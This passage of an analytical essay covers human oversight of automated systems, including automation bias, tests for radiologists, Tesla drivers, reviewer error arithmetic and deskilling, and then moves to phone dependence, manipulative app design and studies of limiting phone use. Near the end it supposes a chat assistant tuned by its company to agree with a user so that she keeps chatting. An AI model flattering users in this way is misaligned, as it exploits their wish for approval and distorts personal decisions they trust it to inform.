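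Even if the person in charge is looking, she may not know what is going on. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this. A driver who looks up from her phone can see the road at once, but she doesn't know that the van on her left has been drifting for the last minute.

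Skills also fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring a system may perform like a beginner when she takes the controls. The first people to supervise an automated plant learned their skills by running it manually, but their successors won't have that experience. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

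Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed progress and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect even people who are paying attention. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who sees that software rates a defendant as likely to reoffend. The score makes her more aware of facts that support it, so her own reading of the file is no longer an independent check.

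Some of this bias is reasonable, because if a program is nearly always right, it makes sense to spend your attention on something else. But when nothing goes wrong for a long time, people can develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. Someone who approves a software agent's requests all day is at risk of this, and an officer with only seconds to approve each military target may have no time to do anything but agree.

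### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

1. **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
2. **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what she could do about it.
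3. **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is severely short of sleep may be unable to, and so may someone whose job is so dull that no normal person could concentrate on it.
4. **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

On this view, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for how she does the job. She may still do it badly. For example, a racist who oversees a university's admissions software could use his power to reject the black applicants it ranks highly. The definition also protects supervisors from unfair blame. If an employer creates a job in which nobody could stay attentive, the person who holds it isn't responsible for the errors she misses through inattention, whatever the terms of her contract.

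The framework by Gaube and colleagues divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, people need the right information, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, and there must be an action that would work in the circumstances. One of their examples is software that checks head scans for bleeding. The table gives possible ways to test a radiologist who reviews the software's results.

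| Condition | What the radiologist needs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | The right information | Collect scans that the software got wrong, and see whether anything on her screen could have revealed the mistake |
| Epistemic access | The ability to notice it | Mix known errors into her normal work and count how many she catches |
| Epistemic access | A correct interpretation | Show her the software's confidence in several results, ask how often it is wrong at that level, and compare her answers with its record |
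| Causal power | The authority and skill to overrule the software | Ask when she last overruled it and what happened, and have her read some scans without it |
| Causal power | A correction that works in time | Measure how long her correction takes to reach the doctor treating the patient |
| Self-control | Attention that lasts | Compare how many errors she catches in the first and last hours of a shift |
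| Fitting intentions | A motive to find mistakes | Find out whether her employer rewards speed, and how much extra work she makes for herself by disagreeing |

Planting known errors is probably the most informative of these checks, though someone has to remove them before they affect a patient. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because a radiologist who finds a mistake in every tenth scan will be more alert than usual. This makes the test slow. If 3% of results are wrong, she has to review about 1,000 scans to see 30 errors.

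The check on motives matters because measures meant to make people careful can have the opposite effect. Sterz and colleagues point out that staff who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may stop overruling it. They also describe a hiring manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. Her duties conflict if she can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look weaker on paper.

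Having several supervisors isn't necessarily better than having one. Gaube and colleagues tested their framework on a case of automated hiring and found that two people officially shared the oversight, and that each might leave it to the other.

### What drivers know and what they do

What drivers of partly automated cars understand can differ greatly from what they do. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, analysed 99 of 103 interviews with people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot or its more experimental Full Self-Driving Beta, leaving out four in German. Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to act and accept responsibility for the car.

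The drivers knew these rules, but many didn't follow them consistently. Thirty-nine described driving with both hands on the wheel and 13 with only one. One driver rested their hands under the wheel on motorways and jiggled it whenever the car displayed a prompt. Another no longer paid full attention on familiar roads. Nineteen explicitly agreed that they had to stay in control and take responsibility.

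Many were more careful with the Beta, which they trusted less. Twenty-six said their alertness depended on which system they were using, and 28 said the same of their readiness to step in. The system that made fewer mistakes got less supervision, as Bainbridge would predict.

Some drivers thought automation made them more attentive because they could look further ahead instead of constantly adjusting the steering. They may be right, but they were judging their own attention. The researchers also recruited mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts and counted what people happened to mention, so the numbers don't show how common each habit is among drivers in general.

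In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) directly observed 14 drivers who were new to partial automation over a month with Autopilot. The drivers learned the pattern of the car's attention reminders and discovered when they had time to do other things. A carmaker that measures how quickly people respond to reminders could therefore conclude that drivers are becoming more attentive when they are only getting better at answering reminders.

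### Feeling in control

Asking people whether they feel in control may not be enough to test whether they are. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared drivers' feeling of control with what they did. They put 24 people, mostly from a Dutch university, in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. The simulated car kept to 50 km/h on a country road and helped to steer while it overtook slower traffic. On every automated drive, it failed to detect one motorcyclist and steered towards him without warning, so that only the driver could prevent a crash.

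Drivers tried two ways of sharing the steering with the car, four times each. Under shared control, the driver and the car both applied force to the wheel all the time. Under traded control, the car steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over, and it gradually resumed steering after she relaxed her grip.

Drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations faster under shared control and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist. They also tended to report a stronger sense of control. This suggests that people supervise better when they have something to do.

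After the researchers allowed for the type of steering and other aspects of the driving, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. They had expected the opposite. Feeling in control may have made drivers complacent, but then reactions should have been slower under shared control, where the feeling was stronger. Alternatively, drivers who react late may feel more in charge because they have to turn the wheel further.

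The car was following a fixed path, so it had no understanding of the drivers, but they also felt that it understood them better when it resisted their steering less.

George and colleagues present their results as preliminary. The sample was small and fairly young, nobody was in real danger, and the drivers knew the software might fail. A real driver on her hundredth uneventful trip would probably react more slowly. But the study gives testers a reason not to accept a driver's sense of control as proof that she has control.

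People's impressions still have some value, however. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those with one. If a supervisor says that nothing she does makes a difference, a tester should take her seriously.

### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

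Suppose a program produces 1,000 results, of which 30 are wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong ones, leaving 15. She also wrongly overturns 2% of the 970 correct ones, which adds about 19 errors. The total is now about 34 errors instead of 30, so the results would have been more accurate without her review.

Whether review reduces errors depends on three numbers: the share of results that are wrong (*p*), the share of those that the reviewer corrects (*d*), and the share of right results that she wrongly overturns (*f*). Review reduces the number of errors only if

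*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Here, 0.03 × *d* must exceed 0.97 × 0.02, so she has to fix more than about 65% of the errors, or at least 20 of the 30. Alternatively, she could still fix only half of the errors but overturn fewer than about 1.5% of the correct results.

The task gets harder as the program improves. The next table assumes that she still wrongly overturns 2% of the right results.

| Wrong results per 1,000 | Errors she adds | Share of wrong results she must correct to break even |
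|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 30 | 19 | 65% |
| 20 | 20 | 98% |
| 10 | 20 | Impossible, since correcting all 10 isn't enough |

A reviewer who was useful when a hospital bought its software may do harm after a few updates make it more accurate, even if she works as well as ever. Her work may also get worse, because staying alert for errors is harder when they are rarer.

Counting errors isn't enough if some matter more than others. If the program's 30 errors are missed bleeds, and the reviewer's own errors only send healthy patients for a second scan, we might count each missed bleed as five ordinary errors. She then prevents the equivalent of 75 ordinary errors and adds 19, and she would be worth having even if she caught only 13% of those bleeds. Somebody has to choose the weights, and both patients and hospitals have an interest in that choice.

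### Whether people and machines do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments comparing people, software, and the two combined. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

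The average includes both gains and losses. Combining people with software tended to improve on either alone when the people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the software was better. The losses were in tasks where people had to make a decision. Tasks where they created something, such as a piece of writing, looked more promising, but there were far fewer experiments on those.

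These results don't rule out having a person check software that is better than she is. In most of these experiments, she saw the software's advice on every case and then decided, which is different from watching a system and stepping in occasionally. Doing better than both the person alone and the software alone is also a demanding standard. Gaube and colleagues call it synergy and distinguish it from the more modest aims of catching errors and taking over when a system fails. A driver who usually steers worse than her car is still useful if she brakes for a white lorry that the car fails to detect.

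An organisation can't assume that a person and a program will make up for each other's weaknesses. If its software already outperforms its staff, the organisation should have specific evidence that staff review helps, such as results from tests with planted errors.

### Loss of skill among endoscopists

A reviewer who passes the test today may fail it next year if she gets out of practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. Doctors there use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it.

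The researchers compared these unaided examinations in the three months before and after the software arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, so Bainbridge's worry may apply even to people who learned their skills long before the software existed.

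The study was observational, though, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with the software, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The patients may have differed too. Even with the software, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before it arrived. If loss of skill were the whole explanation, we might expect the software to have made up more of the difference. It would also be surprising for experts to lose so much skill in three months.

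The result is therefore a warning that needs a better test, such as a trial that randomly assigns doctors to work with or without the software and regularly measures how well all of them perform without it. Meanwhile, a hospital could monitor its own doctors' unaided performance, which it needs to know anyway in case the software breaks down.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and argued that this can make matters worse. His argument is roughly as follows:

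1. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
3. The policies nevertheless reassure the public and officials that the algorithm is safe to use.
4. They therefore help governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and they shift the blame for failures onto the staff who oversee them.

He proposes that institutions carry the burden instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public could then review the agency's case.

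Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Operators have sometimes spotted a machine's errors, and researchers are learning what helps them do so. If reviewers fail because they have too little time, information, training or authority, an employer can give them more. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, similarly blame fictional oversight on organisations that give reviewers too little time, evidence or authority to do the work.

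This reply weakens the second premise but doesn't refute it. It shows that oversight could work under the right conditions, but an agency needs to know whether oversight works in its own case. Green's proposal already allows for cases where it does, because an agency with good reviewers could demonstrate that they are good.

### What the remedies achieve

The remedies have had uneven results. One of the most popular is to have software explain its answers. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, explanations helped students see that a program was relying on snow, but that fault was obvious once someone pointed it out. Kasneci and Kasneci cite several studies in which explanations did not reliably stop people from trusting wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people either explanations or the software's confidence.

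Training seems to work best when it includes failures. According to Sterz and colleagues, people who see a system's errors in training can become better at recognising those errors later. The benefits vary between studies, and such training may not prepare people for new kinds of error. To preserve operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested letting them take manual control briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't possible.

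Requiring a judge to think about a case before she sees the risk score can reduce automation bias, because the score then has less influence on her. People tend to like a system less when it requires this of them. It also takes longer, so an employer who rewards speed may undo the benefit.

Designers can also give reviewers fewer cases. Suppose the program with 30 errors in 1,000 results could pick out 200 doubtful results containing 24 of those errors. The same reviewer, checking only these, would correct 12 errors and add about 4. That leaves about 22 errors instead of 34, including six that nobody would see because the program didn't pick them out. In a related method, the program offers a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one, and a person chooses only when the list has more than one answer. Sterz and colleagues report that this method has made decisions more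 accurate in certain tasks.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and more autonomy, which may help them stay attentive and motivated. The simulator study fits this advice, since drivers who kept steering reacted sooner than those who mostly watched.

Unlike the other remedies, time and authority are necessary for review to work at all. A radiologist with five seconds per scan won't find many mistakes, and one whose corrections nobody reads can't prevent any harm. But a radiologist with an hour per scan and the final say may still miss mistakes.

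After adopting a remedy, an organisation has to test its reviewers again with the real workload and the current version of the software, because no remedy is reliable enough to assume that it worked. If the reviewers still fail, the organisation should assess the system as though nobody were reviewing it, and ask whether it would be willing to use the system without review.

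## Judging whether dependence on a phone is a loss of control

A radiologist who checks software is protecting someone else, whereas a phone user has to protect herself, because the software she needs to monitor is also acting on her. Many people say they have lost control of their phones, and often they mean that they depend on them. Depending on a device means relying on it and being unable to give it up without real difficulty or loss.

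People have always depended on tools. A short-sighted woman can't drive without her glasses, and a walker in unfamiliar hills may not get home without a map. Neither has lost control of anything, and the glasses give the driver more control over her car. So anyone who claims that depending on a phone is a loss of control has to identify something true of phones, or of some uses of them, that isn't true of glasses.

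The theory of guidance control, on which a person must act from a process that responds to reasons and is her own, suggests asking two things:

1. Does the person's use of the device respond to her own reasons to stop?
2. Is the process that leads her to use it her own, or did somebody build it to exploit her?

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about moral responsibility. Applying it to phones is an inference, and so are the resulting verdicts.

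Depending on glasses is clearly not a loss of control. The wearer takes them off to swim or sleep, and nobody designed them to keep her wearing them longer than she wants. Her optician profits from them without exploiting her, so profiting from what someone uses is not in itself exploitation.

Whether someone has lost control is a separate question from whether anyone tried to take it from them. A man who plays patience with a pack of cards until three every morning may be unable to stop even when he has an ordinary reason to. He has lost control, but he has no one to complain about, because nobody designed the cards to keep him up. A woman who closes her video app whenever her lunch break ends hasn't lost control, but she can still object that the company tried hard to keep her watching.

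The requirement to respond to reasons is too easy to meet if taken literally. Almost everyone would put down a phone if the fire alarm rang, and for Fischer and Ravizza that is enough to meet it. Their standard makes sense for deciding whether to blame someone. But a person who wants to know whether she controls how she spends her evenings should consider whether she would put the phone down for the reasons that come up on ordinary evenings, such as an early shift or a child who wants to talk.

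### Phones as parts of the mind

Some philosophers think a device can be part of a person's thinking, which would make it much closer to her than glasses are. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, use the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players therefore often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If an implant in a player's brain turned the shape, we would call that part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to describe the turning differently because it happens on a screen.

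Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes there too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers say he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Either can fail, since someone could steal the notebook and Inga could be too drunk to remember the address.

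In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook count as part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he accepts that information automatically, and he consciously accepted it at some earlier point. They are less sure that the last feature is necessary.

Some parts of a phone meet these standards much better than others. A list of addresses that its owner typed in meets them about as well as Otto's notebook does. A video feed meets them poorly, because its user has never seen most of what it shows her and doesn't consult it to decide what to do. Bruineberg and Fabry (2022), in *Extended mind-wandering*, observe that philosophers who apply the extended mind to digital technology have concentrated on tasks such as remembering and navigation, whereas people often use their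 phones without any task in mind.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, dependence on a device needn't be a loss, any more than Inga's dependence on her memory is. But tampering with the device becomes more serious. They suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. If a shopkeeper secretly changed the route to the museum in Otto's notebook so that it passed the shop, that would be much like altering his memory, and Otto wouldn't notice, because he accepts whatever the notebook contains. Otto wrote his notebook himself, but the software on a phone is written and continually rewritten by companies with their own aims.

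### How help turns into exploitation

Open Forum's *The six-legged smart phone* is about those aims. In it, the philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks summarise a 2025 journal article that compares phones to parasites. A parasite lives in or on a member of another species, its host, and gains at the host's expense. Head lice, for example, feed on human blood and make people itch. When both species gain, biologists call the relationship a mutualism. Bacteria in an animal's gut get food there and help the animal digest.

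A mutualist can evolve into a parasite. On the Great Barrier Reef, small fish called cleaner wrasse eat parasites and dead skin off larger fish, which benefits both. Sometimes a wrasse cheats by nipping its host. The larger fish may then chase it away or stop visiting, and biologists think such policing helps keep mutualisms in balance. A host can police its partner only if it can detect exploitation and respond to it.

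Brown and Brooks think phones began as mutualists, because they helped people keep in touch and find their way. As phones became nearly indispensable, some of the most popular apps came to benefit app companies and advertisers more than users. Users can't police these apps the way reef fish police the wrasse, by detecting exploitation and no longer visiting. The exploitation isn't easy to detect, since companies don't disclose which features keep people scrolling. Users also can't easily stay away from their phones, because banks and governments have moved services onto them, and anyone who picks one up to pay a bill is one tap away from the feed.

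On this account, being unable to do without a phone isn't itself a loss of control, but it takes away the user's main defence against an app that exploits her. Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice can't reliably restore the balance, and call for collective measures such as legal limits on addictive features.

The parasite comparison is limited because bearing a cost is different from losing control. Someone might benefit from an app that manipulates her into exercising, or lose a fortune on a hobby she freely chose. In ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, Brown advises people to ask who is benefiting whenever they use their phones. The question is a good way to become suspicious of an app, but the answer doesn't settle whether the user has lost control of it. Brown also qualifies the comparison in ANU's *Smartphones* (2025), where she says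 that it applies to some apps rather than the whole phone, and that it holds "at least some of the time".

### Influence and manipulation

Advertisers and friends also try to influence people, so critics of phones need to explain what makes some influence exploitative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An advertisement that describes shoes as waterproof gives a woman a reason to buy them that she can check. An app might send her its most tempting notifications at eleven at night because it has detected that she gives in when she is tired, and this works better if she doesn't know the reason for the timing.

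In *Is There a Duty to Be a Digital Minimalist?* (2021), the philosophers Aylsworth and Castro describe a method from *Hooked*, Nir Eyal's guide for designers. A notification prompts the user to open the app. Sometimes she finds something very rewarding, such as news that her post is popular, and sometimes something dull. She then puts in some effort, perhaps by posting again, which gives her a motive to come back. Eyal compares the unpredictable rewards to those of slot machines.

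A company can exploit a weakness in its users without understanding it. *Attention is all they need* (2024) describes how companies show two versions of a feature to large numbers of users and adjust the design towards whatever increases engagement. If one version increases engagement more because it makes people lose track of time, the company may adopt it without anyone intending that effect.

A feed's influence can be covert even though most users have heard that feeds try to hold their attention, because a user who knows this in general still doesn't know which of her weaknesses tonight's feed relies on. If she did know and still couldn't stop, the influence would no longer count as manipulation under the definition, but she would still have lost control, because her use wouldn't respond to her reasons.

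### A duty to protect one's own autonomy

Aylsworth and Castro believe users have a moral duty to resist dependence on their phones. Their main example is the comedian Esther Povitsky, who says she opens a book, blacks out and finds herself on Instagram. They argue that she isn't governing herself on any of several theories of autonomy, because her urge to check Instagram conflicts with the desires she wants to have, her judgement about what she ought to be doing, and her long-term plans.

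They take their argument for the duty from Kant. In outline, it runs:

1. Rational agency, the capacity to set and pursue ends, has a value that doesn't depend on what anyone happens to want and that nothing else can replace.
2. We ought to respect anything with that value as an end, and never treat it merely as a means.
3. Each person therefore has a duty to cultivate and protect her own rational agency.
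4. If she has that duty, she ought to aim to be a digital minimalist, meaning someone who uses digital technology intentionally, so that it doesn't conflict with her ends.

Kant would call this an imperfect duty, because it requires a person to adopt an end but lets her decide how, and how far, to pursue it. She needn't give up her phone. An app that repeatedly reminds her to exercise can even strengthen her agency if exercise was her own goal. But a person who joins a social network to keep up with old friends may end up compulsively checking how her posts are doing. Aylsworth and Castro think she is then using the network on its developers' terms.

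Premise 4 needs evidence that phones threaten rational agency. Aylsworth and Castro contrast phones with cigarettes, since a smoker can keep thinking about a problem while she smokes, but someone reading her feed can't. This is plausible as a point about interruptions, but their stronger claim, that phones make people worse at concentrating over time, is less well supported. Part of their evidence is Eyal's book, which may exaggerate the power of its methods because its readers want to hear that they are powerful. They also cite findings that students addicted to their phones get worse results, but students who are already struggling may reach for their phones more often. The argument can work without the stronger claim, because frequent interruptions are enough to keep people from pursuing their ends.

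The duty also need not ask too much of a user, even if Brown and Brooks are right that individuals can't win against technology companies. Because the duty is imperfect, she can fulfil it by deleting one app or supporting a rule against autoplay, even if she still stays up too late sometimes. It would be unfair to blame her for losing a contest that a company has spent years rigging, and her failures don't excuse the company.

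### The case for worrying less

Sceptics reply that this worry assumes a self-sufficiency that nobody ever had. The Society Pages' *Apps, Autonomy, & Anxiety* (2012), by a sociologist, argues that apps only expose how dependent and easily influenced people already are. We already ask for advice from friends, therapists and clergy, who have biases too. An app is one more source of advice, and people often ignore it. The sociologist, for example, argues with her satnav and tries to trick it into choosing the route she wants.

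She is right that nobody decides in isolation, but personal autonomy doesn't require that. A woman may get most of her values from her family and still accept them as her own. The older influences that the article mentions also include the controlling partner and the manipulative friend, whom we already see as threats to a person's autonomy. These examples show that apps aren't uniquely bad, but they don't show that apps are harmless.

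The World Economic Forum's *You're addicted to socializing, not your smartphone* (2018) reports a suggestion by the cognitive anthropologist Samuel Veissière that people spend so much time on their phones because humans evolved to watch others and to want others to watch them. If so, much of what looks like addiction to a device is an ordinary wish for company, and that wish is a person's own reason to pick up her phone. But she may still be unable to put it down. People probably evolved to like sugar too, and some can't stop eating sweets.

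The sceptics' best argument is that many users would endorse their habits on reflection. A nurse who watches silly videos after a shift may say that this is how she relaxes, and it would be presumptuous to tell her to read a novel instead. Bruineberg and Fabry argue that using a phone with no particular task in mind is much like letting one's mind wander, which few people regard as a failure of self-government. According to *Extended mind-wandering and cognitive rail-roading* on The Brains Blog, they tentatively suggest that an ordinary daydream often concerns one's own plans and relationships and may bring some self-insight, while wandering through a phone might not. Even if so, people are entitled to spend time on things that bring them no self-insight.

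The nurse's endorsement carries more or less weight depending on how she arrived at it. *Technology, Autonomy, and Well-Being* distinguishes choices that feel autonomous from choices in which a person exercises the abilities that autonomy requires. The nurse may feel free because she has never added up the hours. To test this fairly, someone could show her the total, explain how the feed picks its videos, and ask her again after a week without it. If she still says the time was well spent, critics should believe her, because if they dismissed that answer too as an effect of the app, nothing she could say would count as her own view.

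### Four uses of one phone

These arguments can't yield a single verdict on phones. Suppose the nurse has diabetes and recently moved to a new city. She uses her phone to find her way around, watch videos in bed, get warnings about her blood sugar, and ask a chat assistant whether she should leave her partner. She depends on it for at least three of these.

A driver who can't cross the city without a navigation app depends on it, but she hasn't lost control. She picks the destination, and if she sees that a road is flooded, she turns round and the app works out another route. She may never learn her way about, which will matter when her battery dies, but that is a loss of skill, and she may reasonably prefer to spend her effort on something else. She would have lost control if she followed the app's directions even into a river, or if the company secretly sent her past the shops of businesses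 that paid it.

**The video feed.** She means to stop at half past eleven and usually stops at midnight. She isn't helpless, since she would put the phone down at once if a neighbour knocked, but she keeps watching even though her early shift is a good reason to stop. The feed selects whatever is likely to keep her watching, and the company gains from the half hour she regrets. On these facts she has partly lost control, even though she depends on the feed least of the four uses and could delete the app tomorrow and lose very little. A colleague who watches the same feed for ten minutes at lunch, and stops when she has to, has kept control.

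**The medical alert.** A sensor under her skin measures her blood sugar, and her phone sounds an alarm if it drops too low while she is asleep. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) counts attention-catching notifications among the things that are hard to ignore, like a person shouting next to us. She wants an alarm she can't ignore, because she has it to stay alive. If a second test shows that her blood sugar is normal, she can turn the alarm off and go back to sleep. She depends on this use of her phone more than any other, but it takes no control away from her. It gives her some, because without it she could do nothing about a drop in blood sugar that she slept through. False alarms would make the device unreliable, which is a separate fault from taking away control. She would have a complaint about control if the maker added alerts to get her to open its app more often.

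The chat assistant is the hardest of the four cases to judge. A navigation app works from a destination she has chosen, but when she asks the assistant whether to leave her partner, she is partly asking what she should want. The answer may change the values she would use to judge it. Sceptics reply that an app is one source of advice among many. That holds if she also talks to her sister, but it is much weaker if she asks only the assistant and does what it suggests.

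She can check whether she is responding to her own reasons by describing the quarrel to the assistant again, this time as her partner would. If the assistant then gives the opposite advice, and she would have followed either answer, her decision depends on how she described the quarrel. She can also try to explain the decision a few days later without mentioning the assistant. If she can give reasons she accepts, the assistant helped her think, as a good friend might have.

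Whether the process is her own depends partly on what the company trained the assistant to do. If the assistant sets out considerations that she can weigh for herself, it is at most persuading her openly. If the company tuned it to agree with her so that she would keep chatting, it exploits her wish for approval in a way she is unlikely to notice, and she should trust its warmest answers least. She usually can't find out which kind she has. It is reasonable to conclude that she keeps control if she uses the assistant to collect considerations and then decides for herself, and that she starts to lose it when she lets the assistant decide for her.

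## Measuring unwanted device use and choosing a remedy

Total screen time doesn't measure how much control a person has lost over their device use. If a nurse watches videos for half an hour longer than she meant to, her total combines the half hour she regrets with the hour she enjoyed and the time she spent finding her way across the city. A colleague who practises Spanish on his phone for three hours a day, exactly as he planned, has a much higher total but hasn't lost any control.

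A better measure is the gap between how much someone uses a device and how much she would have chosen in advance to use it. If the nurse decides at breakfast to watch for an hour and then watches for an hour and a half, her unwanted use is half an hour.

Plans made at breakfast aren't always wise, though. She might have a good reason to watch more than she planned after a shift in which a patient died, and some people make plans too strict for anyone to keep. It helps to ask her again the next day. If she still wishes she had stopped, and nothing came up that evening to justify carrying on, we can count the half hour as unwanted.

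### What a person would pay for a limit

People may say they want to use their phones less because it sounds respectable, so economists prefer to observe their choices, such as whether they pay for an app that locks them out after a set time. A person who always keeps to her plans has no use for such an app, since it can only restrict her.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes temptation with a single number, γ. Beforehand, a person values *x* hours of use at *u*(*x*). When the time comes, she chooses as if the value were *u*(*x*) + γ*x*, so each hour seems worth γ more than it did in advance.

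Suppose the nurse judges at breakfast that, after *x* hours of watching, watching a little longer is worth 2 − 2*x* dollars per hour. This value falls to zero after one hour, so she plans to stop then. In the evening γ adds $1 per hour, so she carries on until 3 − 2*x* is zero, which takes an hour and a half. By her breakfast standards, the extra half hour costs her 25 cents. Over 20 evenings she loses $5, so she should be willing to pay up to that much for a limit that stops her after an hour each evening.

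That assumes she knows how tempted she will be. If she expects γ to be only 50 cents, she predicts that she will watch for an hour and a quarter, at a cost of about 6 cents an evening. She will then pay no more than $1.25 for a limit that would save her $5. A person will pay nothing if she doesn't foresee any temptation, already leaves her phone in the kitchen at night, or worries that the app might lock her out in an emergency, so an unwillingness to pay doesn't show that she is in control.

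Someone's willingness to pay for a limit on her phone use doesn't prove that she uses her phone more than she wants to. She may want to please the researchers, have misread the price list, be curious about a new app, or want to keep her son off her phone. To rule out these explanations, researchers need to find out whether people keep using their limits after the novelty wears off, and whether the people who pay most also say they overuse their phones.

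### Separating habit from failed self-control

Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind from March to July 2020. They recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and analysed data from the 1,933 who finished. An app recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Their combined use averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

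To detect habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 fewer minutes a day than the others, a drop of 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used them 19 fewer minutes a day for the next three weeks and 12 fewer for the three weeks after that. If earlier use had no influence on later use, the effect should have ended with the payments.

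A habit isn't necessarily a failure of control, since a person may be glad to have it. To detect failures of self-control, the researchers separately let a random 60% of participants set daily limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and most people couldn't extend a limit without waiting. Setting limits was optional and unrewarded. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and in the final weeks 78% of those who had the feature still kept limits tight enough to affect them. On average they gave up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, though 42% wouldn't give up anything.

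Curiosity is an unlikely explanation because people kept using the limits. Those who used them more also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down, which would be surprising if they had just misread a price list. It is harder to rule out that people wanted to please the researchers, because the surveys encouraged them to set limits that matched the use they had described as ideal.

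Using a model that combines both effects, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people would use these apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because in the model unwanted use also strengthens the habit of using the apps. The larger figure depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price, so the 22 minutes is better evidence. Even that overstates the drop in total phone use, because about 12 of the 22 minutes went to other apps on the same phone, though some people may have preferred those.

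The average also hides large differences between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems cause less than 10 minutes of unwanted use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It puts the average loss at $4.62 over three weeks, or less than 30 cents per unwanted hour. Most of those hours were apparently only a little worse than what people would have done instead. A person can therefore lose control often without being much worse off, though she may mind the loss of control itself more than the dollar figure suggests.

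The participants were not typical Americans, and they took part early in the pandemic, before short videos became so popular. When the researchers weighted the results to match the national population, their estimate of the problem increased.

### Taking the internet off the phone

Whether people chose their device use is a separate question from whether they would be better off with less of it. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 people to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online with a computer. Half started the block straight away, and the others started two weeks later.

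In the group that started at once, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose to 265 after the block ended. The group's well-being, mental health and performance on an attention test improved, while the waiting group didn't change until its own block began. The improvement in attention was about as large as the decline that comes with ten years of ageing.

The widely quoted result that 91% of participants improved on at least one of these three measures is less impressive than it sounds, because someone whose three scores went up or down at random and independently would have an 87.5% chance of doing the same. The comparison with the waiting group is much stronger evidence. But everyone knew whether they were blocking the internet, and people who expect to feel better often say that they do. This is less of a worry for the attention test, where the effect was smallest.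 A third of the participants did not complete all the surveys, and those who dropped out had worse mental health at the start.

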